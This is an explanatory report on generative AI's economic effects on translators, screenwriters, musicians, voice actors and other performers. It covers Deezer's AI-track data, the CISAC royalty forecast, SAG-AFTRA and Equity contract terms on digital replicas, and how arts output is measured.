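Causation could have run the other way, since people might turn to an app because their area has few translators. To account for this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable in the full paper, which compares 695 local labour markets. The result held up when they used this variable, a factor that affects how much people use the app but has no other influence on translators' jobs.

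Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports the study's estimate that there are about 28,000 fewer translation positions in total. These are mostly jobs that employers never created rather than jobs they cut. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody is made redundant when an agency hires one translator instead of two.

National figures follow a similar timeline. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth in the number of interpreters and translators nearly stopped around 2010. Their pay relative to the average worker's peaked at about the same time and then began to decline. More recently, as AI translation has improved, the number of translators has fallen.

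In early 2024, Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members about generative AI. The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) reports that 36 percent of the translators who answered had already lost work to it and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. So at least 7 percent had lost income without losing work, presumably because their fees had fallen. The sample of translators was small, since the survey's 787 respondents, a total given by WritersServices, also included writers and illustrators. The results are now old, though the Society was still relying on them when it launched a campaign for human translators in June 2025, according to Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*.

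Lower fees often come with a change in the job. In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, usually for less money per word. Suppose she used to earn $250 a day by translating 2,500 words at 10 cents each. If post-editing pays 4 cents a word, she has to correct 6,250 words a day to earn the same. Whether she can do that depends on the quality of the draft, since a bad one can take almost as long to fix as the text would take to translate from scratch.

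Book publishers have started using AI for translation. In January 2026, the French division of Harlequin, the romance publisher, replaced many of its translators with AI tools and freelance post-editors, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis plans to use AI for books that would sell too few copies to pay for a human translation. If it uses AI only for those books, readers get books they couldn't otherwise read and no translator loses a commission.

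The same article mentions a study in which 98 percent of translators' work overlapped with tasks people ask Microsoft's Copilot to do. Like other measures of exposure, this figure doesn't show how much work translators have lost. Many of the requests to Copilot may be for emails and menus that nobody would have paid to have translated.

Literary translators probably have more protection, because some publishers care strongly about a translator's style. Daniel Slager of Milkweed Editions, an American literary press, told PEN America that the publishers adopting AI misunderstand how language works in literature. But the market for literary translation is small and already paid badly. The 17 translators and 20 editors interviewed for PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing* between January 2025 and February 2026 complained mainly about low pay and lack of recognition. Like illustrators, literary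 translators can also lose the routine work that pays their rent, such as translating manuals or contracts.

### Screenwriters

Hollywood screenwriters earn residuals, which are extra payments when a company reuses a film or series they wrote. Residuals from streaming had grown every year since the services began, but in 2025 they fell 4.6 percent, from $346.6 million to $330.7 million. The Russian film site Фильм Про reported these figures from the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, in *Конец потокового Клондайка*.

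AI is an unlikely cause of the drop in residuals. Writers earn residuals on scripts they have already sold, so a model that could write a new series would not directly reduce them. The drop came from older films and shows that streaming services license from studios, while residuals for work made for streaming rose to $77.8 million. AI could have had an indirect effect if viewers were watching generated videos instead of old sitcoms, but a much simpler explanation is that services cut their spending on licences.

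Employment is a better indicator of displacement, and it has fallen much further. According to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, 27 percent fewer members of the Guild's western branch reported any earnings in 2025 than at the 2022 peak. But, as with other film jobs, the end of the streaming boom and the 2023 writers' strike are more likely causes than AI. The Guild's health plan lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, partly because there was less work after the strike, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*.

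Writers' upfront pay fell by 24.5 percent over the same period, slightly less than the number of writers with work did. If that figure is for the total paid to all writers, average pay among those still working rose by about 3 percent, even though more than a quarter of the jobs were lost.

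## What has happened to musicians?

On Deezer, a French streaming service, AI-generated songs make up about half of new uploads but only 1 to 3 percent of plays, and many of those plays are fake. Songwriters' royalties and revenue from recordings both grew in 2025. According to a widely reported forecast, AI will cost music creators 24 percent of their income by 2028, but so far royalties have grown at about the same rate as in the forecast's scenario without AI. Composers of background music are probably the most vulnerable, though there is little direct evidence about their earnings.

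### Uploads and plays on Deezer

By October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on the busiest days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Belfiore (2026) reported in July, in *Deezer*, that the AI share of daily uploads had passed half for the first time that summer.

Part of the gap between AI songs' share of uploads and their share of plays arises because uploads are all new, while people spend much of their listening time on older songs. Suppose songs from the past year get 20 percent of plays and half of those songs are AI-generated. If listeners played the AI songs as often as the other new ones, AI songs would get 10 percent of all plays. They get far less, so AI songs must attract many fewer plays on average than new songs by people.

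Deezer's rules also reduce the AI share. Since 2025, it has kept AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and the playlists its staff compile. AI music could therefore be more popular on services that recommend it.

Nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who switched to Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). In the survey itself, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no such tracks.

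Even a very small share of AI music could produce the 57 percent figure. If each newcomer had 500 songs and AI tracks were spread among them at random, only about 0.17 percent of the songs would need to be AI-generated for 57 percent of people to have at least one. The true share could be higher if some people collect AI music. Still, the figure is better evidence that AI songs reach many listeners than that people play them often.

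### How fake plays affect the count

Song generators let fraudsters spread bot plays over thousands of tracks, which looks less suspicious than a million plays of one unknown song. Wendel reports that up to 85 percent of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. The share was 70 percent a year earlier, according to AI Musicpreneur, a marketing blog.

Deezer puts AI tracks at 1 to 3 percent of plays. If 85 percent of those plays are fake, real people listening to AI music account for 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays, or 15 to 45 of every 10,000.

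Deezer leaves the fake plays it detects out of its royalty calculations, so human musicians lose money only to genuine AI listening and to fraud that Deezer misses. If Deezer caught every fake play, AI tracks would receive less than half a percent of the royalty pool. If a service with the same mix of plays caught none, AI tracks would receive 1 to 3 percent. Human musicians' losses from AI tracks may therefore depend more at present on how well services detect fraud than on how many people like AI songs.

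These estimates could be too low. The 85 percent figure for fake plays is a maximum, and if only half were fake, genuine listening could reach 1.5 percent. Deezer's detector may also miss songs from unfamiliar generators and count them as human. The company sells the detector to other music businesses, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise fraud.

Deezer labels AI tracks but still accepts them and pays royalties when real people play them. Belfiore reports that the company plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or left unplayed for several months. It also intends to let users remove AI music from their search results by the end of 2026. Wendel reports that 41 percent of streaming users in the survey wanted such a filter.

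### Where the 24 percent forecast comes from

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, launched a report on cultural policy on 18 February 2026 (imec-SMIT, 2026). UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* reported that music creators "could see their revenues fall by 24 per cent" by 2028, and that people in film and television might lose 21 percent.

Both percentages come from *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which the consulting firm PMP Strategy produced for CISAC, the international confederation of royalty societies. These societies collect money when someone streams, broadcasts or publicly performs a song, and pass it on to songwriters, composers and their publishers. CISAC says on its website that it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies".

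The forecast for music has four steps:

1. **Measure current income.** The study uses the royalties that societies collected in 2023, which came to €11.8 billion. This leaves out concert fees, session fees, teaching and what performers earn from their recordings.
2. **Project it without AI.** Royalties grow by about 6 percent a year and reach €15.8 billion in 2028.
3. **Estimate the losses.** For each source of royalties, the study assumes a percentage that fully AI-generated music will take from human work.
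4. **Add them up.** The total loss in 2028 is €3.8 billion, or 24 percent of €15.8 billion.

| Source of royalties | 2023 | 2028 without AI | Share lost to AI | Loss in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | €4.5bn | €6.9bn | 30% | €2bn |
| TV and radio | €3.4bn | €3.5bn | 22% | €0.7bn |
| Live and background music | €3.1bn | €4.2bn | 21% | €0.8bn |
| CDs and video | €0.4bn | €0.4bn | 21% | €0.1bn |
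| Other | €0.3bn | €0.7bn | Little or none | – |
| **Total** | **€11.8bn** | **€15.8bn** | **24%** | **€3.8bn** |

(The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The third step is the weakest. PMP Strategy based the percentages on interviews and workshops with royalty societies and other industry experts, because there was hardly any data on AI music sales in 2024. Nearly half of the interviews it lists were with people from royalty societies, and none were with Suno or Udio, two of the best-known song generators. CISAC's team also helped check the assumptions. These people know the music business well, but their organisations gain if lawmakers believe the threat is large.

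The study assumes that AI music will take about 20 percent of revenue on existing streaming services by 2028, mainly through playlists for moods and activities such as studying. It expects AI to take 57 percent of what businesses spend on music from production libraries, which license ready-made tracks for videos, adverts and shops. It also assumes that AI songs will mostly replace human ones, with only €1.4 billion of their roughly €11.4 billion in streaming revenue in 2028 coming from new spending. It assumes that AI companies pay creators nothing for training, so any licence fees would reduce the loss.

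UN News's wording is also misleading, because the 24 percent is a loss relative to a future without AI rather than a fall from current income. If PMP Strategy's forecast were right, creators would receive €12.0 billion in 2028, slightly more than in 2023. With inflation of 2 percent a year, that would be a real fall of about 8 percent, which is still serious but only a third of the reported figure.

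The 21 percent forecast for film and television, a loss of €4.5 billion in 2028, covers the people who write, direct and translate the work. It measures income differently, counting upfront fees as well as royalties. Only about €0.1 billion of the loss would come from royalties. Most of the rest would come from producers paying people less because AI tools do some of the work. The assumed losses are 15 percent for directors and their co-authors, 20 percent for screenwriters and 56 percent for translators who write subtitles and dubbing scripts. The figure for translators looks more plausible than it might have a few years ago, given how much work other translators say they have lost.

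### How the forecast compares with royalties so far

Music royalties came to €12.59 billion in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. PMP Strategy had projected €12.4 billion, assuming no losses to AI.

*CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that royalties for all kinds of creators totaled about €15.5 billion in 2025, up 11.3 percent. Judging by the shares in the article, music accounted for about €14.0 billion. However, about 52 percent of the overall growth came from an American society, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, whose figures CISAC included for the first time. Without that society, music royalties would have been about €13.2 billion, almost exactly what PMP Strategy projected for 2025 in a world without AI.

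The study's forecast put AI at about 5 percent of streaming revenue in 2025 and implied that songwriters would lose about €0.3 billion from streaming alone. Yet digital royalties rose by 27.9 percent, or about 12 percent without the new member. AI tracks still got only 1 to 3 percent of plays on Deezer in late 2026, even with the fakes included.

AI may still have cost songwriters money. If royalties would otherwise have reached €13.6 billion in 2025, because of higher subscription prices for example, then something, possibly AI, reduced them by 3 percent. Societies also often receive money months after people hear a song. The study predicts that most of the loss will come later, as AI's share of streaming revenue grows fourfold between 2025 and 2028. But for that share to reach 20 percent by 2028, listeners would have to adopt AI music much faster than they have so far, or services would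 have to promote it, and Deezer has done the opposite.

### Which musicians are losing work?

Composers of background and production music are most at risk from generative AI, because their clients seldom care who wrote a track. On a stock image platform with similar customers, sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent.

But royalty figures are a poor way to tell whether the same thing is happening in music. Composers often sell library tracks for a flat fee, which never passes through a royalty society. Royalties from television and radio fell by about 3 percent in 2025, which might partly reflect AI music in cheap programmes, but broadcasters have also been losing audiences to streaming. Royalties from live and background music rose by 7.7 percent, but growth in concert royalties could hide any losses from shops and restaurants switching to AI music to avoid paying for licences.

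Germany offers a slightly better test, because the German society GEMA reports fewer stadium events and large concerts there in 2025. Its income from live and background music still rose from €502 million to €530 million, so a large loss of background royalties is unlikely in Germany so far. Sales figures from production libraries would be more useful, especially if they separated tracks made with AI from the rest.

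Session musicians play on other people's recordings, usually for a fee. The CISAC forecast leaves them out, and American payroll figures for film and sound recording don't separate them from other staff. They are likely to lose work wherever composers do, because an advertiser who generates a jingle doesn't need a composer or a guitarist. They can also lose work on songs that people still write themselves. A songwriter who used to pay a singer and a drummer $400 to record a demo might now generate their parts. Generative AI has very likely cost session players some income, but these data don't show how much.

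Songwriters as a group have not visibly lost income yet. Royalties have grown, and the worldwide revenue of music publishers, who manage the rights to songs, rose by almost 10 percent to $12.2 billion, according to an estimate by the research firm MIDiA reported in Schlinger's *Midia sieht starkes Wachstum im Music Publishing* (2026). But these totals don't show what a typical songwriter earns. CISAC represents over 5 million creators in all art forms, according to its *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024). If they had shared the €15.5 billion equally, each would have received about €3,100, before publishers took their part. A few hit songwriters receive much more and most members must receive less, so many could lose income while the total grows.

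Musicians who record under their own name compete most directly with AI tracks on streaming services. By Deezer's figures, they have lost very little of the royalty pool. The pool also seems healthy. Streaming brought in nearly 70 percent of the record industry's $31.7 billion in 2025, and services had 837 million paying subscribers, according to AFP's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026).

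Some people listen to AI music outside the streaming services. According to figures in PMP Strategy's study, Suno's users were generating about 860,000 tracks a day in July 2024, while streaming services received about 143,000 new tracks a day from all sources. Most of Suno's tracks therefore can't have reached the streaming services. Deezer's count doesn't include people who play their own songs on Suno, but these listeners take money from human musicians only if they stop paying for music elsewhere. The growth in recorded music revenue suggests that few have done so.

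New musicians may have more trouble getting noticed than established ones. Daily uploads rose from about 20,000 in 2018 to 143,000 in 2024, so a newcomer's first song faced heavy competition even before AI songs were common. Musicians who make ambient or other mood music are also more exposed than most to competition from AI. PMP Strategy classified 41 of Spotify's 100 most-followed playlists as mood playlists. People who play one while working may not notice a change of artist, especially since most listeners can't identify AI songs in blind tests.

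Live performance is the safest kind of musical work. PMP Strategy assumed no loss of royalties from concerts, because audiences go to see particular musicians. Royalties from live and background music rose by 9.6 percent in 2024, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025), and rose again in 2025. These royalties go to songwriters, though, and a few stadium tours can account for a lot of them, so they don't show what a wedding band or a jazz trio earns. AI is unlikely to have taken much work from small acts directly, because a café that wanted to save money on a pianist could already play recordings. But if musicians who lose other work turn to performing, they will compete for the same bookings.

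### Licensing deals and musicians' share

The large record companies first sued the makers of song generators and then began to license music to them. Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. In the settlements, the two record companies agreed to license their music for new AI services. The blog AI Musicpreneur, a weak source, reports that Sony, Universal, Warner, the distributor Believe and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, have also joined Spotify in what it calls an AI licensing coalition, but that name doesn't indicate how much money will change hands.

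Record companies want to negotiate AI licensing deals themselves. IFPI's *Music in the EU 2026* (2026) asks European lawmakers to "enable market-led AI licensing", which would leave prices to the companies. That may produce higher fees than a rate set by law, but it would also let labels decide much of what happens to the money.

It is unclear how much each musician will get from these deals, even if labels pass on about 35 percent of the money, the share of their other revenue that artists received in 2023. A streaming royalty is tied to a particular song, but a training fee may cover a whole catalogue, so labels need another way to divide it. If an AI company paid $100 million to train on 10 million tracks and the label passed $35 million on to artists, an equal split would give them $3.50 per track, or $175 for a musician with 50 tracks. Dividing the money by number of plays would send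 most of it to stars. Session musicians who took a flat fee for a recording would probably get nothing either way, even though the model was trained on their playing.

Licence payments would also have to be large to matter to the industry as a whole. AI licences worth $500 million a year would add 1.6 percent to 2025's recorded music revenue. That would more than offset the revenue lost to AI music at today's level of genuine listening on Deezer, but it would be far too little if AI took 20 percent of streaming revenue.

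Songwriters depend on separate licences from publishers and royalty societies, and some of these licences are at an earlier stage. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* that the French body that oversees royalty societies has urged seven of them, including the songwriters' society Sacem, to agree on common principles for their first AI licences. This could make it harder for an AI company to sign the cheapest society first and use that deal to push down the others' fees. Societies also have more leverage when courts side with them, as a German court did in November 2025 when it ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics.

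## What has happened to actors and voice performers?

Voice actors face the cheapest competition from AI. In an American survey in early 2026, 21 percent of them said they knew they had lost work to it. The evidence about screen acting, dubbing and audiobooks consists mostly of individual cases. Actors have won more control over AI than most other artists because their unions can bargain with film studios and game companies. But the resulting agreements don't cover performers who work for other companies, and they can't help a dubbing actor in Berlin when a Hollywood star agrees to have their own voice cloned for the German version.

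### How can AI replace a performer?

Voice performers are the cheapest performers to replace with AI because the client needs only a sound file. A generated film actor has to move convincingly, react to other people and look the same in every shot. A model trained on recordings of one person can read any script in that person's voice, and clients can also use a generic voice. Either kind can narrate a training video, a phone menu or an audiobook.

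Film producers can also make a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. They can scan an actor on set or build the replica from existing footage, then use it to change a line or finish a scene without her. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* distinguishes these replicas from independently created ones, which an actor can license to films she never works on. Replicas can therefore earn actors money as well as take work from them. They could also widen the income gap between actors, much as recording did between singers in Rosen's theory. A sought-after actor could appear in more films than she has time for, which would leave fewer parts for others.

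TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* gives the much-publicised "AI actress" Tilly Norwood as an example of a wholly synthetic character, one that isn't a copy of anyone. Producers can also fill a stadium or battlefield with generated people instead of hiring background actors, whose faces the audience barely sees.

There don't seem to be any figures on how many parts or days of crowd work actors have lost in these ways. Overall employment is a poor measure of these losses. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Duke University, but strikes and the end of the streaming boom explain much of that.

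### How many voice actors have lost work?

The best figures come from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American group that campaigns for laws on AI. Its survey for *The State of Voiceover* (2026) received 1,379 anonymous responses between 22 January and 22 February 2026. NAVA recruited through social media posts, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own list of about 4,000 contacts. Nobody knows how many people saw the survey, and those who had lost work to AI had more reason to answer.

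About 21 percent, or roughly 290 people, said they had knowingly lost work to AI voices. KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs*, a press release on a radio station's website, puts the rise since 2025 at six percent, which must mean percentage points. Enterprise DNA's *Voice Actors Head to DC as AI Job Losses Hit 21 Percent* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of 14 percent, which would make the rise seven points. The radio station's headline suggests the 2025 figure may have been just under 15 percent.

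NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025) received 1,305 responses from similar places. Neither survey's sample was random, so part of the six-point rise could come from a change in who answered. If both had been random, chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large. Enterprise DNA also says the losses are accelerating, but two surveys aren't enough to show that.

According to NAVA, some respondents knew they had lost work to a synthetic voice because the client told them it was faster and cheaper. Others inferred this when work from a client stopped with little notice, though the client might have run out of money or hired another actor. Some had found a copy of their own voice, which shows that someone cloned it but not necessarily that the actor lost a job. The survey also misses losses that actors never hear about. For example, an actor who auditions for an advert and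 gets no reply won't learn that the client chose a synthetic voice.

The 21 percent is well below the 46 percent of British illustrators and 58 percent of British photographers who reported losing work to AI. This is weak evidence that voice work is safer, because the questions and samples were different. The figure also doesn't show how much anyone lost, since an actor who lost one $200 job counts the same as one who lost half her income.

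In Britain, about 58 percent of the subscribers who answered the survey for Voiceovers' *State of the Industry Report 2025* (2025) called the industry unhealthy, though they were less worried than the year before. The figure reflects their mood, and AI is only one possible reason for it.

### Dubbing, audiobooks and games

Dubbing actors speak a film's lines in another language. AI tools can translate the script and speak it in a copy of the original actor's voice. The CISAC forecast for film and television leaves out dubbing actors, even though voice cloning could replace all of their work.

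Most of what is known about dubbing, audiobooks and games comes from individual cases. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, records cases in which people cloned Chinese actors' voices without permission and the actors lost contracts. Many found it hard to take legal action, partly because they lacked evidence.

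*‘I can’t be friends with the machine’* (Whiting, 2025) argues that AI has hit voice actors in games hard, and mentions a video in which the Australian actor Thomas G. Burt describes the effect on his livelihood. Fortune (2024), by contrast, describes a performer named Magee, who had managed a craft brewery and driven deliveries before getting a first break in the industry through paid work on an AI voice. Some game studios were also using AI for placeholder lines when testing scenes. These accounts show that AI is both taking and creating work, but not how much of each.

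The number of AI audiobooks would be a misleading measure of lost work, because many of those books would never have had a narrator. Suppose a human narrator costs $2,500, a synthetic voice costs $100, and a synthetic voice reduces a book's audio sales by a quarter:

| Audio revenue with a human narrator | Profit with a human | Profit with AI | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | −$1,000 | $1,025 | A new audiobook, and no lost job |
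| $4,000 | $1,500 | $2,900 | The narrator loses the job |
| $20,000 | $17,500 | $14,900 | The narrator keeps the job |

In this example, narrators lose the books that would have brought in between $2,500 and $9,600. Listeners prefer a human voice, but that preference doesn't bring in enough extra revenue to cover the added cost of a human narrator.

### What do American union agreements require?

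In December 2023, after a long strike, SAG-AFTRA members approved a film and television contract with rules on AI, with 78 percent in favour. Its successor, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, won 91 percent of the votes (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), but only about 19 percent of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). A video game contract passed in July 2025 with 95 percent in favour (Comics Beat, 2025).

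Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the new film and television terms, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* covers the games contract. These are the main rules on replicas:

| | Film and TV, 2023 | Film and TV, 2026 | Video games, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | For each project, but not for dubbing | Also for dubbing, if shooting starts in July 2027 or later | For each described use, and usually not in advance for future games |
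| Pay | Open to negotiation for independently created replicas | At least the day rate, plus residuals, for independently created replicas | By the line, at about ten words a line |
| Disclosure | 48 hours' notice of a scan | Also notice to the union of some AI training deals | A report on replica use within 90 days of a game's release |
| Strikes | Only uses agreed beforehand | No use if the performer could refuse the work | Performers can suspend consent |

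An actor has to sign her consent separately, after reading a reasonably specific description of what the producer plans to do. But SAG-AFTRA acknowledges that a producer can decline to hire an actor who won't agree to a scan, so the right to refuse is most useful to actors who are hard to replace.

Background actors are much easier to replace, and the 2023 contract limits how producers can use their replicas. A producer who would have hired someone for a week can't scan her on Monday and use the replica for the other days. Producers also can't use replicas to avoid employing the required number of background actors on union terms. The rule is less help to background actors when a producer generates a crowd of artificial people instead of scanning anyone.

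The 2026 contract closes some gaps in the earlier one. It treats a replica built from ordinary footage like one made from a scan. Producers can still alter a performance without new consent if the change fits the script, but they can no longer rewrite the script afterwards to justify the change. It must fit a script the actor had received by the time she last performed the scene. The minimum fee for an independently created replica also means producers can no longer save on the actor's fee by using one for a one-day part.

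The new contract also sets stricter rules for producers who want to use a wholly synthetic character. The 2023 contract required them to notify the union and bargain. Now they also state that they don't intend to use such a character in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a replica of a real actor. The union can take violations to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned from the part.

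SAG-AFTRA's leaders expect this to limit synthetic actors to a few unusual cases, according to RedShark News (2026). Whether it does will depend on how arbitrators interpret "value". A producer might argue that a character who never ages is valuable in a long-running series. The definition also excludes generated characters with a human voice, so a producer could avoid the test by hiring someone to speak the lines. That would preserve a voice job but not an on-screen one.

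Neither film and television contract lets actors veto the use of their performances to train AI. Since July 2026, a producer that sells another company the right to train a public, commercial model on those performances has had to tell the union and, if the union asks, discuss the deal. This duty doesn't seem to apply to a studio that trains a model for its own use. Even when it applies, the contract doesn't guarantee actors a share of the money.

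Paying by the line suits video games, where a replica could otherwise generate thousands of lines for the price of one recording session. Some games generate a character's replies during play, so nobody can count the lines in advance. The minimum pay for this use is 7.5 times the normal rate, according to GamesBeat. Other uses of independently created replicas in games have no minimum, according to Mondaq, so a little-known actor could still accept a very low fee.

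The games contract also raised minimum pay by 15 percent immediately, with three further rises of 3 percent. By November 2027, minimum pay will be about 26 percent higher than before ratification. This helps actors who get work, but it also increases what a studio saves by using a generic synthetic voice instead.

Actors can also sell voice replicas for adverts. A 2024 deal between SAG-AFTRA and Narrativ, an online marketplace, lets them charge for their voice and decide which advertisers may use it, according to Reuters' *Hollywood union strikes deal for advertisers to replicate actors' voices with AI* (2024). ILN IP Insider (2025) reports that the union's 2025 contract for commercials requires written consent and at least 48 hours' notice of how an advertiser will use a replica. These terms give actors control over their replicas but don't create demand for any particular voice.

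### Equity in the UK

British actors have waited longer for AI protections. In June 2026, the agreement between their union, Equity, and Pact, the trade body for film and television producers, still contained none, according to The Canary (2026). The lack of protections matters more in Britain than it might elsewhere, because British law gives people no general right to control their own image.

In December 2025, Equity asked the 7,732 performers who had worked under the Pact agreement since 2021 whether they would refuse digital scanning on set. IBC reports that 75 percent of them voted, and 99.6 percent of those voters said they would refuse. The ballot wasn't binding, but it was a credible threat, since Equity says 90 percent of British film and television is made on these agreements, according to the Morning Star.

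In November 2026, Pact made Equity a three-year offer. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), citing The Guardian, says producers would have to pay for using a performer's replica and get permission for each project. During a strike, they couldn't use replicas that require the performer's consent. Minimum fees would rise by 24 percent for films with budgets above £50 million and by 9 percent for television. Equity had also sought a consent requirement for AI training, but the offer includes no explicit protection against such training.

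Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, reports that Equity recommended its members accept an agreement on AI protections. The ballot closed on 30 November, and if members voted yes, the agreement will take effect in January 2027. It covers featured artists and stunt performers but not background actors.

### Whom do the agreements leave out?

Union contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and many employers of voice actors haven't signed. Actors on non-union jobs have only the protections they negotiate themselves. Some union members take these jobs too. In the 2026 American voice survey, 154 SAG-AFTRA members admitted to doing unauthorised non-union work, according to NAVA. They made up 11 percent of all respondents, and a larger share of the union members who responded.

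SAG-AFTRA's *Attention All Members Who Do Audiobook Narration Work* forbids members to make voice replica deals with audiobook companies that have no union contract. If enough well-known narrators comply, a company that wants their voices has to negotiate. But the company can still clone a non-member's voice or use a generic one, and then members lose the replica fee as well as the work.

Micro-dramas, series of very short episodes for phones, are another gap. When a major studio makes one, pay is negotiable and some of the usual contract terms don't apply. If the studios start making many of them, the union can ask for talks. If the talks fail, it can publish advice for actors who negotiate alone.

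Overseas performers can lose work through a decision they have no part in. From July 2027, the American contract will let an actor stop a producer from using a replica to dub her into German. If she agrees to the replica, the German actor who would have dubbed her loses the job. The new rule may save some dubbing work, because a few stars will refuse, but its purpose is to protect the person whose voice the producer copies.

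Consent rules have the same limit for everyone who competes with synthetic voices. They control who may copy a particular actor, but they don't stop a client from choosing a synthetic voice that resembles nobody, or one whose owner agreed to license it.

Laws can protect performers whom union contracts don't cover. California passed two laws on digital replicas in September 2024, according to SAG-AFTRA's timeline of its work on AI. The union also wants Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill against AI-generated imitations of real people. Some 16,000 members had signed a letter supporting the bill by June 2026, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026). Such a law would give non-union actors a claim against someone who cloned their voice, but not against a client who replaced them with a generic synthetic voice.

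### Theatre and other live performance

People who buy a theatre ticket pay partly to be in the same room as the actors. A generated performance on a screen would be closer to a film, and theatres have competed with films for over a century. This is probably one reason in-person entertainment has kept growing while film employment has fallen.

Performing live isn't enough to protect someone if the audience has come for something else. Cinema musicians played live, but their audience had come for the film. A stage actor is safer because the audience came to see her. A shopping centre announcer is in the musicians' position, since shoppers don't care whether the voice is live. Dancers have strong protection in a ballet but less in a music video, where viewers see only a recording.

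Like painters, stage actors could still lose income indirectly. Synthetic voices could replace them in the voice work and adverts that pay their bills between plays, or screen actors who are short of work could compete with them for stage parts.

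## What is creative work worth, and does it matter who makes it?

Arts and culture accounted for 4.2 percent of American output in 2023, but that figure is a poor guide to what artists earn or how much other people value their work. Some of the benefit of art goes to people who never pay for it, so AI can replace artists in the market even when society would be better off keeping them. AI's effect on artists depends in large part on whether audiences care who made a work. In experiments, people usually rate a story or song lower once they learn AI made it, but they don't always pay less for it. When they aren't told, they often like AI work and assume a person made it.

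### The arts' share of national output

The newest American figures, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2023* (2025), put the value added by arts and culture (a business's sales minus what it buys from other businesses) at $1.17 trillion. Core arts industries, such as performing arts, museums and design, contributed only $265.8 billion. Supporting industries, which include information services, contributed $873.8 billion, about three-quarters of the total. Arts and culture made up 9.8 percent of Washington state's output, the highest share of any state, mainly because of publishing and retail. Publishing usually includes software in these statistics, so Washington's share may reflect companies such as Microsoft and Amazon more than the work of local novelists and painters.

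The arts and culture sector can grow without the gains reaching the people who do the work. In 2023, its value added rose by 7.6 percent, before adjusting for inflation, while employees' pay rose by 3.6 percent and the number of jobs by 0.3 percent.

The total can even stay the same while artists lose all their income from it. Suppose a publisher sells $1 million worth of picture books and spends $400,000 on printing. The remaining $600,000 is value added, and someone receives every dollar of it:

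| | With freelance illustrators | With an image model |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's staff | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Illustrators | $100,000 | $0 |
| AI company | $0 | $10,000 |
| Publisher's profit | $200,000 | $290,000 |
| **Total** | **$600,000** | **$600,000** |

Córdova (2026), in *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?*, reports that the Bureau stopped publishing the account in February 2026, so there will be no official figures for the years when generative models improved most. She thinks creative workers have lost a tool for building political power. Rushton (2026), in *Culture’s share of Gross Domestic Product does not matter for arts advocacy*, also regrets the loss, because researchers used the data, but argues that the arts' share of output has no bearing on whether governments should fund them. Advocates like to point out that the arts are bigger than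 agriculture in these tables. Rushton attributes this to farms' success in producing food so cheaply that it makes up a small part of the economy, even though people would give up concerts long before food.

### What would people pay for culture they don't use?

People can value a museum they never visit because they are glad it exists, want others to enjoy it or want to pass it on to future generations. Economists call this non-use value. Ticket sales don't measure it, so researchers have to use surveys. *Applications of non-use values in the context of culture and heritage report* (2026), produced for the British culture department (DCMS), describes four survey experiments with more than 13,000 British adults. People who hadn't visited London's Natural History Museum in the past three years said they would give an average of £11.95 a year to preserve it.

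Nobody actually had to pay, so people may have exaggerated. To see what distorts the answers, the researchers gave different groups different versions of the questionnaire. The average offer was 30 percent higher without a short script warning people about biases in such surveys, and 36 percent higher when the possible amounts were listed from highest to lowest instead of lowest to highest. This comparison is a sound test of whether the wording caused the difference, but it can't show how much people would really give.

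Doubling the size of a proposed cut to the museum's services did not significantly change how much people offered to prevent it. They may have been expressing general support for museums rather than valuing a particular change. Adding such figures up is therefore risky, because someone who would give £12 to this museum wouldn't necessarily give another £12 to each of a hundred others.

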